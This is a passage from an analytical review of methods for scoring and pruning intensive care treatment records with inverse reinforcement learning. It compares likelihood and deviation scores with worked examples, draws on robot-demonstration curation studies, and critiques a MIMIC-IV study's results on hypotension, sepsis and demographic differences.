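The repaired formula also averages the log-probabilities, where the printed one sums them. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each further decision lowers the sum, however good it was. A patient whose doctors wrongly wait at all five decisions gets a sum of 5 × log 0.21 = −7.8. A patient whose doctors treat correctly at all 50 decisions gets 50 × log 0.79 = −11.8, so the analyst would delete the stay with no errors first.

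Robotics researchers have found the same problem in real data. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested scores meant to identify good recordings of people steering a robot arm. One score, which adds up irregularities in the arm's speed over the whole recording, separated better from worse operators with an accuracy of 0.952, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The length of the recording alone achieved 0.957. When Bassi divided the score by the number of steps, its accuracy fell to 0.582.

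*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme case by working through the algebra of another published score, which was meant to measure quality. The score uses a Fourier transform, which splits a movement into frequencies. Because it adds up all the frequencies, it reduces to the squared length of the recording times the average squared distance of the robot's hand from a fixed point. That distance varies little within a task, so the score ranked the recordings almost exactly as length did, with a rank correlation of 0.999 on one task. Shuffling the positions into random order would not change the score.

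For the robots, a recording's length was some indication of the operator's skill, because clumsy operators take longer. On one task, Xu and colleagues trained a robot on the shortest half of the recordings, and it succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% when trained on a random half. In intensive care, patients mostly stay a long time because they are very sick. Pruning by a summed score would therefore remove the patients who needed the most treatment, whether or not the treatment was good.

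Dividing by the number of decisions removes this bias but introduces a milder one in the opposite direction, because averages over a few decisions are noisy. Suppose doctors get 10% of decisions wrong in every stay, and the analyst deletes stays in which at least a fifth of the decisions were wrong. The analyst would delete about 41% of five-decision stays but only 2% of fifty-decision stays. The deviation score is also an average, so it has the same bias. To reduce it, the analyst can compare each stay only with others of similar length, as Bassi did with the robot recordings, or pull the averages of short stays towards the overall average before ranking them.

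### The deviation formula

The deviation score of a stay is

C = (Π exp(r_sel − r_opt))^(1/n).

Here r_sel is the expected reward of the treatment the doctor selected, and r_opt is the expected reward of the treatment that is optimal according to the first round. Each is the average of the learned reward R over the patient's possible next states, Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s′).

Bovenzi and colleagues describe C as a geometric mean of exponential losses and call it a more comprehensive measure of optimality. It is simpler than it looks. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and taking the nth root divides the total by n, so

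C = exp(−mean reward loss).

The exponential function preserves the order of numbers, so C ranks the stays exactly as the average loss does. The geometric mean only changes the scale. If a doctor makes five decisions about low blood pressure and wrongly waits once, the loss is 0.4 for that decision and 0 for the other four. The mean is 0.08 and C is 0.923.

The paper also gives the plain average as a separate quantity, L. It describes bad stays as having a "more negative" mean loss, but the formula subtracts the selected treatment's reward from the optimal treatment's, so larger positive values are worse. The later instruction to exclude stays with the highest mean loss is consistent with the formula.

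The formula relies on expected rewards, so the score doesn't change if a doctor treats a patient correctly and the pressure stays low anyway. Bovenzi and colleagues stress that they do not penalise doctors for outcomes, and the formula is consistent with that claim.

### Looking only one step ahead

The expected reward in the formula covers the patient's next state and nothing after it. This can put two treatments in the wrong order.

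Suppose a fast drug restores normal pressure within an hour with probability 0.8 but wears off, so the pressure is low in the second hour. A slower treatment gives normal pressure with probability 0.5 in the first hour and 0.9 in the second. If each hour of normal pressure is worth 1, the fast drug has the higher expected value over one hour (0.8 against 0.5), but the slower treatment has the higher expected value over two (1.4 against 0.8).

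The result depends on what "optimal" means, which the paper doesn't specify. If the optimal treatment is the one with the best next state, a doctor who gives the slower treatment has a loss of 0.3, even though it is the better choice. If the optimal treatment is the one with the best long-run value, it is the slower treatment, and a doctor who gives the fast drug has a loss of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. That decision contributes a factor of exp(0.3) = 1.35, so the worse choice raises the score.

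Using action values (Q) fixes this, because they include later rewards as well as the immediate one. The loss is the highest Q in the state minus the Q of the treatment given, so it can't be negative. In the example, the fast drug has a loss of 0.6 and the slower treatment has a loss of 0.

How much this matters depends on the disease. A vasopressor works within minutes, so the next reading may capture most of its effect. Antibiotics, one of the five options in the sepsis data, take much longer to help. The one-step formula gives them little credit for a recovery days later, and it may score a doctor's decision to start them no higher than doing nothing.

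### One grave error in a long stay

Averaging also hides serious mistakes in long stays. Suppose a doctor makes one decision with a loss of 0.5 and every other decision is perfect. In a stay of five decisions, the mean loss is 0.1 and C is 0.905. In a stay of 50 decisions, the mean loss is 0.01 and C is 0.990. The mistake harms both patients equally, but the second stay gets the same score as one in which each of the 50 decisions has a trivial loss of 0.01.

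The robot experiments suggest that this sort of error does a lot of damage. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, simulated a robot arm that carries an object to a target and spoiled 40% of the demonstrations by making the arm let go partway. A policy trained on the mixture succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one trained only on clean demonstrations.

Bedi then tried seven scores for finding the spoiled demonstrations. Five did no better than chance or only slightly better, and two of those tended to rate the spoiled demonstrations above the clean ones. The two that worked, with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.76 on the same scale as before, both used where the arm had been as well as how it moved. Pruning with the more accurate score raised success to 48.0%, which closed a little under half of the gap, while pruning with the other raised it only to 37.3%. The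 less accurate score compares each demonstration with the overall behaviour of the dataset, which Bedi suspects weakens the signal.

These results come from one simple simulation with three training runs per condition, and Bedi chose an error that was likely to be missed by scores based only on the arm's actions. They still give some reason to doubt that an average over a whole stay will catch one disastrous decision. Bedi also ran a version with small disturbances, such as trembling, in which a general outlier detector found nearly all of the bad demonstrations (0.97). The same detector was close to chance on the dropped objects (0.54), so demonstrations that look unusual are not necessarily the ones that do harm.

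An analyst who worries about grave errors could rank stays by their largest single loss, but this brings back the problem with length. If 2% of decisions are grave errors, about 10% of five-decision stays contain at least one, and so do 64% of fifty-decision stays. The ranking also then depends on whichever state has the worst estimates. As a compromise, the analyst could compare the largest losses of stays of similar length and have a clinician read the highest-ranked charts.

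### How the two scores are related

If doctors follow the soft policy, we can write down the exact difference between the repaired versions of the two scores, which shows where the two scores will disagree.

The soft policy's formula can also be written as

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ), with V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ).

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) proves this as a lemma, and *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) credits the relationship to work by Ziebart from 2010. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

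−log π(a | s) = (V(s) − Q(s, a))/τ.

The left-hand side is what a decision costs under the likelihood score, so call it the likelihood penalty. Now let M(s) be the highest action value in the state, and add and subtract it on the right:

−log π(a | s) = (M(s) − Q(s, a))/τ + (V(s) − M(s))/τ.

M(s) − Q(s, a) is the reward loss, measured in long-run action values. The remaining term equals log Σ exp((Q(s, b) − M(s))/τ). In that sum, the best action contributes exp(0) = 1, and every other action contributes something between 0 and 1. With K actions, the sum lies between 1 and K, and its logarithm lies between 0 and log K. So

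likelihood penalty = reward loss/temperature + a surcharge between 0 and log K.

The extra term in the penalty depends on the state but not on the doctor's action, and it equals the penalty for the best action. In the blood-pressure example, treating has a probability of 79% and a penalty of 0.23, which consists entirely of the extra term. Waiting has a penalty of 0.4/0.3 + 0.23 = 1.57.

The extra penalty is largest when all the options are equally good, because a soft policy then gives them all the same probability, as *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out. With four equally good treatments, each has a probability of 25%, so whichever one the doctor picks has a penalty of log 4 = 1.39, even though the reward loss is zero.

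The table compares four decisions at a temperature of 0.3.

| Decision | Probability | Likelihood penalty | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats low blood pressure | 79% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Leaves low blood pressure untreated | 21% | 1.57 | 0.4 |
| Picks the slightly worse of two options | 42% | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| Picks any of four equally good options | 25% | 1.39 | 0 |

Under the likelihood score, choosing one of four equally good treatments scores much worse than a small mistake, and nearly as badly as leaving a patient with low pressure untreated. A lower temperature would reduce the problem by making losses count for more. At 0.1, the penalty for leaving the patient untreated is 4.02, while the penalty for choosing among the four equal options is still 1.39. But most of this work sets the temperature by convention, so the analyst hasn't learned from the data how much variety to tolerate.

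Averaged over a stay, the likelihood penalty is the mean reward loss divided by the temperature, plus the mean surcharge. The two scores therefore rank any two stays in the same order if their mean surcharges are equal, which is roughly true when the patients had similar conditions. They are also guaranteed to agree when the mean losses differ by more than the temperature times log K. With four treatments (K = 4) and a temperature of 0.3, that threshold is 0.42. In the blood-pressure example, even a stay in which every decision was wrong has a mean loss of only 0.4, so this guarantee has little practical use.

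None of this holds for the one-step loss that Bovenzi and colleagues print unless the episode ends after one step, as in the blood-pressure example. In a longer episode, a doctor who makes a good long-term choice could have a small likelihood penalty but a large one-step loss.

### Variety that does no harm

Punishing harmless variety can also turn a mild local custom into a strong preference in the second round of learning. Suppose a ward has two equally good drugs, and doctors give one to 60 patients out of 100 and the other to 40, mostly depending on where they trained. A likelihood score based on how often doctors choose each drug ranks those 40 choices lowest. If the analyst deletes 20 of them, the split becomes 60 to 20. A reward that can depend on the drug itself would be 0.12 higher for the more common drug before pruning and 0.33 higher after.

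If the reward depends only on the patient's state, as in Bovenzi and colleagues' model, and the two drugs change that state in the same way, both lead to the same expected reward. The reward loss is then zero for either drug, so the analyst has no reason to delete any of these patients.

Scoring by likelihood also favours patients who are easy to treat. Suppose doctors leave 95% of patients with normal blood pressure untreated and give a vasopressor to 60% of those with low blood pressure. Both are the usual choice, but the penalty (the negative log-likelihood) is 0.05 for the first and 0.51 for the second. A stay with many hours of normal readings will therefore look like excellent care.

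Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) addressed a version of this problem in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*. They wanted demonstrations that were predictable in each situation, but a robot that always does the same thing is perfectly predictable and gives a learner nothing useful, so their score also rewards variety across situations. With a simple table of states and treatments, it would amount to dividing an action's probability in the current state by its overall frequency. If doctors leave patients untreated in 70% of all decisions and give a vasopressor in 15%, the ratio is 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.4 for leaving the healthy patient untreated and 0.60/0.15 = 4 for giving the vasopressor, so the vasopressor now scores higher.

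Hejna and colleagues warn that even with this correction, their score can favour a robot that pauses for a long time, because pausing is easy to predict. They also advise against using it to filter single steps. In one set of recordings, the score was lowest while skilled operators were grasping the object, since the exact moment to close the gripper is hard to predict. Deleting the low-scoring steps would have removed the most important part of the task. Decisions about patients in crisis may well be similarly hard to predict, with good doctors differing slightly in when and how they act.

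An analyst who believes the soft policy can remove the surcharge directly, by comparing the chosen treatment with the most probable one:

τ × log(π(best | s)/π(a | s)) = reward loss.

For the blood-pressure decision, this gives 0.3 × log(0.79/0.21) = 0.4, and for four equally common treatments it gives zero. The calculation needs only the probabilities of the doctors' actions. It would not help with the two drugs above, because it treats the 60–40 split as a real difference in value. Only evidence about the drugs' effects could show that the difference is harmless.

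### What the analyst has to get right

A likelihood score can use either of two policies. One is the soft policy, which, like deviation, depends on the learned reward and the transition probabilities. The other is an imitated policy, which the analyst estimates from how often doctors give each treatment in each kind of state. The imitated policy needs neither a reward nor a model of what treatments do, and it tends to fit better. In Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's hypotension study, imitation matched more of the doctors' actions than either reward-based version did.

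An imitated policy contains only what doctors usually do, so likelihood under it can never count the most common choice in a state as a mistake, but the deviation score can. In the ward example, doctors wrongly leave 70% of older patients with low pressure untreated but treat 79% of younger ones. If the analyst imitates the doctors separately by age, treating an older patient has a penalty of 1.20 and leaving one untreated has a penalty of 0.36, so the likelihood score favours the mistake. A reward that ignores age gives normal pressure a small positive value, and leaving a patient untreated then has a reward loss of about 0.05 at any age. The best argument for the deviation score is that it uses what doctors do for younger patients to correct what they do for older ones.

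That argument assumes that the analyst knows what the treatment does for older patients, but confounding can mislead the analyst about this. In the earlier example of a ward with 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, the charts make a helpful drug appear to lower the recovery rate by 20 percentage points. If recovery is worth 1, every decision to give the drug has an apparent loss of 0.20. Scoring by deviation would count 120 correct treatments as mistakes, including the treatment of 90 of the 100 severely ill patients.

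An imitated policy does not use that false estimate, but it doesn't solve the problem. Doctors treated 60% of patients on that ward, so the decisions not to treat the other 80 look unusual. Of those 80 patients, 70 were mildly ill and had good reason to avoid the drug's side effects. Both scores can flag good decisions when the records leave out something as important as severity.

Rarely used treatments cause another problem for scoring by deviation, even without confounding. Suppose four treatments are equally good, with a true recovery rate of 60%, and the analyst has ten records of each. The 95% margin of error for each estimated rate is about 30 percentage points. The treatment that looks best by luck will appear, on average, about 16 points better than one picked at random, so the estimated reward loss will be about 0.16 when it should be zero. More records would reduce this error,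 but they accumulate slowly for treatments that doctors seldom use.

Better transition estimates could help. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, by Benac, Sharma and colleagues, presents a method for cases where doctors' records cover only some treatments. The method improves the transition estimates by assuming that doctors act almost optimally, and the paper reports better decisions on data from patients with hypotension. But it would fit poorly with pruning, because estimates that already assume doctors chose well will tend to make their usual choices look right, and any mistake the doctors share becomes harder to find.

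Scoring by likelihood works better when the mistakes are isolated slips. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a systematic review, describes a study by Segal and colleagues of software that flags statistically unusual prescriptions as possible errors, without needing information about what doctors were trying to achieve. Its alerts were accurate and clinically useful, with few false alarms, and doctors changed some of their orders in response. But a wrong drug or dose stands out because most doctors don't make that mistake, so these results don't show whether outlier detection can find mistakes that doctors make habitually.

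### Evidence from comparisons

Nobody appears to have compared the two scores on clinical records. Bovenzi and colleagues say only that deviation suited their complex data better and gave consistent results, and that likelihood might work on other kinds of data.

The nearest comparison is Hejna and colleagues' work on robots. Besides their own score, they tested one based mainly on how well a policy trained on all the data predicts each demonstration, which resembles likelihood. Another used a learned value function, which estimates progress towards the goal and so has something in common with deviation. Human experts had rated the demonstrations, so the researchers could check which scores removed the poor ones.

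The prediction-based score did well on two tasks in which operators had made mistakes on purpose. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to the erratic actions in the bad demonstrations. The value-based score also did well on these tasks, probably because the bad demonstrations were much longer. It improved when recordings by members of the public included stretches of aimless play, since play makes no progress towards the goal. It did worse when it was learned from camera images, where values are harder to estimate. These results fit fairly well with the theory that prediction-based scores detect erratic behaviour and value-based scores detect behaviour that achieves little, provided that the value estimates are good. The match with the clinical scores is loose, though, because the value-based score adds up predicted reward over a demonstration, whereas deviation measures the loss compared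 with the best available action.

Removing demonstrations that score poorly also does not always improve what a program learns. Bassi tested a published score that measures how far a robot's movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself. Robots trained on the demonstrations it favoured succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random selection of the same size. On that task, successful demonstrations involved large, decisive movements and failed ones hovered gently near the object, so the score rated the worse demonstrations higher. In a hospital, a score that favours steady, typical care could similarly give a low rating to a doctor who intervenes forcefully in an emergency.

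Xu and colleagues compared several scores with random deletion and with no deletion. Some beat random deletion, but none was significantly better than training on all the data after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Their results do not rule out modest gains. They also suggest that any comparison of likelihood with deviation on hospital records should include both baselines, because the better of the two scores may still be worse than keeping all the data.

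Until someone runs that comparison, the analyst has to choose between the two scores based on which errors they expect and which estimates are reliable. The table describes the repaired form of each score.

| Situation | Preferable score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several treatments are about equally good | Deviation | A harmless choice has no reward loss |
| Doctors share a mistake about one group of patients but treat others well | Deviation, with one reward for all groups | It can count a common choice as wrong |
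| Estimates of treatment effects are poor or confounded | Likelihood under an imitated policy | It doesn't use those estimates |
| Mistakes are rare slips, such as a wrong drug | Likelihood under an imitated policy | Slips stand out from usual practice |
| One grave error may occur in a long stay | Largest single reward loss, among stays of similar length | Averages dilute it |
| Most doctors make the same mistake with all patients | Neither | Both learn the mistake as the standard |

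## What pruning changed in intensive care records

When Bovenzi and colleagues used the deviation score to prune real hospital records, it changed which states had the lowest learned rewards but barely changed which had the highest. Pruning also revealed small differences between demographic groups in how far their care fell short of the learned standard. The study doesn't establish that the new standard is better medicine, mainly because it measures improvement with a reward learned from the same records.

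### Patients, states and treatments

MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, covers admissions to the same Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Bovenzi and colleagues used its diagnosis codes to select 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted each group's readings into 200 states. The hypotension model uses 14 measurements, including blood pressure, lactate and liver enzymes, and the four treatment options listed earlier. The sepsis model uses only heart rate, mean blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Its five options are no treatment, ventilation, glucocorticoids (steroids), antibiotics and vasoactive drugs, which act on the heart and blood vessels.

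The hypotension options don't include fluids, so a doctor who raises a patient's pressure with fluids alone appears to have done nothing. The sepsis options don't include combinations, although many septic patients need more than one treatment. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied 15,601 sepsis patients from the same database. They found that 56.7% were on a ventilator and 59.2% got vasopressors, so at least 15.9% had both. The sepsis states also leave out lactate, which Pradhan and colleagues call one of the two key tools for diagnosing septic shock.

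When a patient has no earlier reading to carry forward, Bovenzi and colleagues fill the gap with a normal value. Pradhan and colleagues warn that this practice probably introduces bias. In their study, 60.2% of patients had no lactate reading on the second day. After adjustment for severity and other factors, women had 6% fewer lactate measurements than men, and Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of having a measurement on the first day. These differences are small, but they mean that a normal or outdated value stands in for a real one more often in some groups than in others.

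### The best and worst states

Bovenzi and colleagues compared the 25 states with the highest rewards and the 25 with the lowest, before and after deleting half of the stays. For hypotension, they report that pruning brought the highest-reward states generally closer to clinical norms, but the figures don't support this. Mean blood pressure improved only slightly, from 68.6 to 68.8 mmHg, while creatinine, lactate and both liver enzymes moved slightly further from normal and heart rate rose from 79 to 81.

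The worst states changed much more. The average level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells, rose from 400 to 813 units per litre (normal is below about 50). A second liver enzyme, AST, rose from 858 to 2,067. High levels of both are plausible signs of a very sick patient, since failing circulation can deprive the liver of blood. But ALT varied so widely among the 25 states that a few could explain the increase. If 22 states stayed at about 400 and three averaged about 3,800, the mean and spread would be close to the published values.

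Some of the worst states also contain recording errors that the researchers' data cleaning evidently missed. Before pruning, their breathing rates had a mean of 38 per minute and a standard deviation of 56. A breathing rate can't be negative, so at least one of the 25 states must average more than 115 breaths per minute, several times the normal adult rate. After pruning, the mean fell to 27, perhaps because one faulty state was no longer among them.

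In the sepsis results after pruning, the oxygen fraction in the best states is 1.00 with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean that every patient in them was breathing pure oxygen. This is strange because ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and doctors give pure oxygen to patients whose lungs are failing. The worst states average 0.94, so the measurement barely separates good states from bad ones. A default value may have filled in most of the missing measurements. If not, the learned reward ranks some of the sickest patients highest.

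### Different cuts and a random control

Bovenzi and colleagues repeated the hypotension analysis with 80% and 20% of the stays, and once with a random half. The next table gives averages over 25 states. It has two rows for unpruned data because the main comparison and the appendix start from slightly different results.

| Stays kept | Heart rate, best states | Lactate, worst states | ALT, worst states |
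|---|---|---|---|
| All (main comparison) | 79.3 | 4.53 | 400 |
| Best-scoring 50% | 81.3 | 5.30 | 813 |
| All (appendix) | 77.5 | 4.32 | 308 |
| Best-scoring 80% | 78.4 | 6.49 | 1,512 |
| Best-scoring 20% | 102.6 | 7.37 | 827 |
| Random 50% | 77.5 | 4.35 | 326 |

In the best states, deleting half of the stays changed the heart rate by 2.0 beats per minute, but the two unpruned results already differ by 1.8. Most of the other small changes there are no larger than the gap between the two unpruned results. These changes are therefore weak evidence that pruning had any effect in the best states.

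Keeping only 20% of stays moved the best states away from normal. Their mean heart rate rose from 77 to 103, above the usual resting limit of 100. Lactate, creatinine and liver enzymes also rose, although blood pressure improved slightly. According to the appendix, higher "pruning thresholds" bring the best states closer to healthy values because they filter out more poor decisions. But in the main text these percentages are the share of stays kept, so the 80% setting filters out the least. Its best states look healthier than those at 20% because they have hardly changed from the unpruned ones.

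The worst states at 20% look more convincing. Their mean blood pressure fell from 78 to 47 mmHg and their heart rate from 88 to 33, and the patients were less conscious. Many of these patients were probably close to death, so heavy pruning may have improved the bottom of the ranking. But it left only about 900 stays for learning 200 rewards.

In the random control, liver enzymes in the worst states hardly rose, so a smaller dataset alone probably doesn't explain the increase under ranked pruning. This is the best evidence that the deviation score picks out something real. But it comes from a single random deletion in one disease, and Bovenzi and colleagues note that the values change with each new draw. That draw also lowered mean blood pressure in the worst states by 12.7 mmHg, compared with a rise of 1.2 under ranked pruning. The liver enzyme ALT also didn't rise steadily with heavier pruning,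 and its largest rise came under the lightest cut. Without many random deletions, we can't tell how unusual the ranked results are.

The second round also changed the recommended treatment in some states. Bovenzi and colleagues argue that the two rewards therefore can't be versions of the same one, and they take the change as a sign of better accuracy. They are right about the first point, but a change can be for the worse, and even deleting stays at random can change a policy. If doctors on a ward treat 51 of 100 patients with low blood pressure, randomly deleting half of the stays has about a one-in-three chance of leaving more untreated patients than treated ones in the data.

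### Low scores, final states and deaths

If low scores reflect poor care, patients with low scores should end up worse off. Bovenzi and colleagues divided the stays into ten groups by score and calculated the average final-state reward for each group. Low-scoring stays tended to end in lower-reward states. For hypotension, final rewards levelled off above the bottom 20% of stays, while for sepsis they generally kept rising with the score.

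The ranking uses decisions rather than final states, but both measures depend on the same learned reward, so they can agree even when that reward is higher for worse outcomes. On the ward where the custom of waiting led the analyst to give normal pressure a reward of −0.64, treated patients get the worst scores. They also reach normal pressure 80% of the time, so their final states have an average reward of −0.51, compared with −0.26 for untreated patients. Low-scoring stays end in lower-reward states, as in the study, even though these patients received the right treatment and did better.

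Bovenzi and colleagues found no statistically significant association between pruning and death in hospital, an outcome that doesn't depend on the learned reward. The p-values were 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis.

The precision of this result depends on the number of deaths, which can be roughly estimated. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* reports that 25.9% of 6,153 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV died within 28 days. If a similar share died in this study and half of the stays were pruned, the margin of error for the difference in mortality would be about 2.2 percentage points. A p-value of 0.51 would then mean a difference of about 0.7 points. The result therefore makes a gap of more than 3 points unlikely but does not rule out one of 2 points, which would be a difference of about 60 deaths among the 3,112 pruned patients.

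Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is not the only outcome or the most nuanced one, and that patients start in different conditions. They suggest that a return to normal vital signs or the length of the hospital stay might be more informative. They are right about starting conditions, since differences in severity can hide differences in care. But severity also affects the alternative measures, and length of stay has a further problem because a patient who dies early has a short stay. Without an association, the learned reward is the only evidence that the pruned decisions were poor, although the lack of an association doesn't prove that they were good.

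### Measuring improvement with a learned reward

Bovenzi and colleagues report that patients with hypotension would gain reward under the policy learned after pruning. A gain is expected if they measured it with the new reward, because a policy that is optimal under that reward can't score lower than the doctors.

On the ward that treats 30% of its patients, each treatment initially has a reward loss of 0.26, so the average loss per patient is 0.08. After the analyst deletes the worst 20 of the 100 stays, normal pressure is worth −1.46, each treatment has a loss of 0.58, and the average loss across the original 100 patients is 0.18. Pruning more than doubles the apparent benefit of following the learned policy, but that policy is still never to treat, so following it would make patients worse off.

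*Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), a thesis, examines a related problem in recommendation systems research, where users with little recorded activity are commonly removed before a system is tested. Pruning as severe as in some popular benchmark datasets removes about 85% of users. The thesis compares tests on pruned and unpruned data and finds that pruning can inflate performance scores when the test data have been pruned as heavily as the training data. In hospital records, testing on all patients would avoid that error, but a reward learned from the pruned stays would still favour the kind of care those stays contain.

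### Whose measured reward changed

Pruning removed similar shares of patients from most demographic groups. The only significant difference was in the sepsis data, where Hispanic or Latino patients were more likely to be pruned. But some groups are small. The hypotension data include only 349 Black patients, so a difference of 5 percentage points between their pruning rate and that of White patients could easily go undetected.

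The groups differed more in how much reward they could gain from the policy learned after pruning. All the significant differences were in hypotension. In the table, the group named first had the larger potential gain.

| Comparison | Patients | Difference in reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 349 and 3,843 | 0.0098 | 0.026 |
| Medicaid and Medicare | 246 and 2,044 | 0.0111 | 0.0098 |
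| Single and married | 1,102 and 2,500 | 0.0138 | rounds to 0 |
| Single and divorced | 1,102 and 413 | 0.0119 | 0.0021 |
| Single and widowed | 1,102 and 398 | 0.0159 | rounds to 0 |

The paper is inconsistent about these results. According to its introduction, the racial difference was in sepsis and the gains in hypotension were uniform, but according to the results and discussion, the difference was in hypotension. The summary table marks language as significant at the 0.01 level and insurance as not significant, but the text gives p = 0.007 for insurance and reports no difference for language. The two table entries are probably swapped, because p = 0.007 would be marked as significant at the 0.01 level.

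Rewards in this study range from −1 to 1, and the best and worst hypotension states are about 1.58 apart. The difference between Black and White patients is 0.6% of that distance. The study also tested four characteristics in two diseases, once for pruning and once for reward, and about one of those 16 tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.003. Marital status meets that threshold, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion, but the overall tests for race (0.036) and insurance (0.007) do not.

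Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment, which suggests that these patients receive worse care. They also suggest that single patients lack a spouse who can argue for better treatment. They acknowledge that age could explain some of the differences by marital status and insurance, since widowed patients and those on Medicare tend to be older.

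Other studies of intensive care offer partial support. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) examined 43,005 stays and found that Black patients were less likely to be ventilated and were ventilated for less time. Single patients also got less ventilation than married ones. These comparisons did not adjust for how ill the patients were, and Meng and colleagues warn of many hidden confounders. By contrast, *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* found similar treatment and hospital mortality across ethnic groups in 17,146 patients from many US hospitals, including after adjustment for illness and hospital characteristics.

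That agrees with the lack of demographic differences in Bovenzi and colleagues' sepsis data. They suggest that clear guidelines leave less room for bias in sepsis, whereas many intensive care units have no protocol for hypotension. This is plausible, but the sepsis rewards also varied widely between the two rounds of learning, which would make small differences hard to detect. They go too far in inferring that departing from the consensus harms all sepsis patients equally.

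The missing fluids could explain part of the racial difference in hypotension. Among Pradhan and colleagues' sepsis patients, 51.9% of non-White patients got vasopressors, compared with 60.8% of White patients, but non-White patients got more fluid on the first day (a median of 2,060 ml versus 1,690 ml). If this pattern also holds for hypotension, more non-White patients would appear untreated, and their measured gap from the consensus would be larger even if fluids were the right choice.

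A group with a larger gap may be receiving better care. Suppose that on the ward with the waiting custom, doctors treat 60% of patients in one small group and 30% of everyone else. The small group recovers more often, 64% of the time versus 52%. But its average loss under the reward learned after pruning is 0.35, compared with 0.18 for the others, so it appears to have the most to gain from consensus care.

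### A consensus drawn mostly from White patients

White patients make up 86% of the hypotension data and 79% of the sepsis data. Bovenzi and colleagues left out American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander patients because each group made up less than 1% of patients. A consensus learned from these data mainly describes how doctors treat White patients. This is harmless only if patients with the same readings should get the same treatment regardless of race.

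Suppose 100 patients have the same reading, 14 of them need treatment, and doctors choose correctly 79% of the time both for those 14 and for the other 86. Doctors then treat 11 of the patients who need it and 18 of those who don't. Most patients go untreated, so the learned policy is to wait, and every treatment counts as a departure from it. If the analyst prunes all 29 treated patients, the only remaining patients who needed treatment are the three who didn't get it.

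Such a mistake would show up as unequal pruning, 79% of one group and 21% of the other. The roughly even pruning across racial groups in this study is therefore reassuring, though it rules out only large errors of this kind. It is not evidence about groups the researchers did not compare, such as men and women.

Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, tend to overestimate it in people with dark skin, so the same reading can mean different things in different patients. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* compared the clips with blood samples in 87,971 patients and found that accuracy differed between racial and ethnic groups. According to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, which summarises that study, Black patients had the highest rate of dangerously low oxygen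 that the clip missed (6.9%). Patients with undetected low oxygen died more often in every group. A doctor who gives a Black patient extra oxygen despite a reassuring reading may be right, but the decision would count as an error because it departs from the consensus. Bovenzi and colleagues' hypotension model avoids this problem by using oxygen levels from blood samples, but a model that used clip readings would not.

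Pruning can also hurt small or difficult groups without lowering average performance. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested several pruning methods on image classification. One method had arguably the best average accuracy in some tests but did very badly on the hardest categories, because it pruned them most heavily. When it kept 10% of one dataset, it removed every image from some categories. *RCAP* (2026) argues that even leading recent methods overlook accuracy on the worst-served group.

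Vysogorets and colleagues propose keeping more examples from categories with high error rates and choosing at random which examples to keep within each category. When they deleted half of a dataset this way, accuracy on the worst category rose from 35.8% to 45.4% compared with training on all the data, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points. A hospital analyst could set a quota for each patient group, but choosing at random within groups would not target the poor decisions that pruning is meant to remove. Error rates for images also come from known labels, and nobody has labelled the correct treatment for each patient.

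The analyst could instead rank stays within each group and prune the same share of each. That would have changed little here because pruning was already fairly even. The ranking would also still use a reward learned mostly from White patients. Learning a separate reward for each group would avoid this, but there are only 349 Black patients with hypotension, fewer than two per state.

Researchers can also compare groups without learning a reward for either. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) proposes imitating doctors' treatment of one group, applying the imitated policy to another group, and measuring how far it departs from the care that group received. Initial plots from 9,306 sepsis stays in MIMIC-IV suggest that women generally got less vasopressor than men, but the paper does not yet quantify the gap between the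 policies. This approach could reveal unequal treatment that a single consensus hides, but it can't be used to tell which group got better care.

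## When a departure reflects information missing from the record

A low score means that a decision doesn't fit the recorded readings. The doctor may have made a mistake, or may have seen something that nobody entered. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors choose between treatments A and B based on blood pressure, which the dataset leaves out. They correctly give A to the 25% of patients whose pressure is low and B to everyone else.

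An analyst who runs ordinary IRL on these records sees one kind of patient and two treatments. The odds of B are 3 to 1, so at a temperature of 0.3, B appears to be worth 0.3 × log 3 = 0.33 more than A. The analyst concludes that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

Pruning would then delete records of correct care. Every patient who got A has a reward loss of 0.33 and every patient who got B has none, so pruning first removes the 25 stays out of 100 in which the patient had low blood pressure. A program that learns from the rest gives B to everyone, which is wrong for a quarter of patients. It would have done so without pruning too, but the unpruned records at least contained a disagreement that someone might have investigated.

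Missing information also distorts estimates of what treatments do. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates nine hours of intensive care in which doctors act partly on unrecorded clinical judgment. A model that averaged the records fitted single steps well, but its errors grew quickly over the following hours, so a good short-term fit doesn't show that the record is complete.

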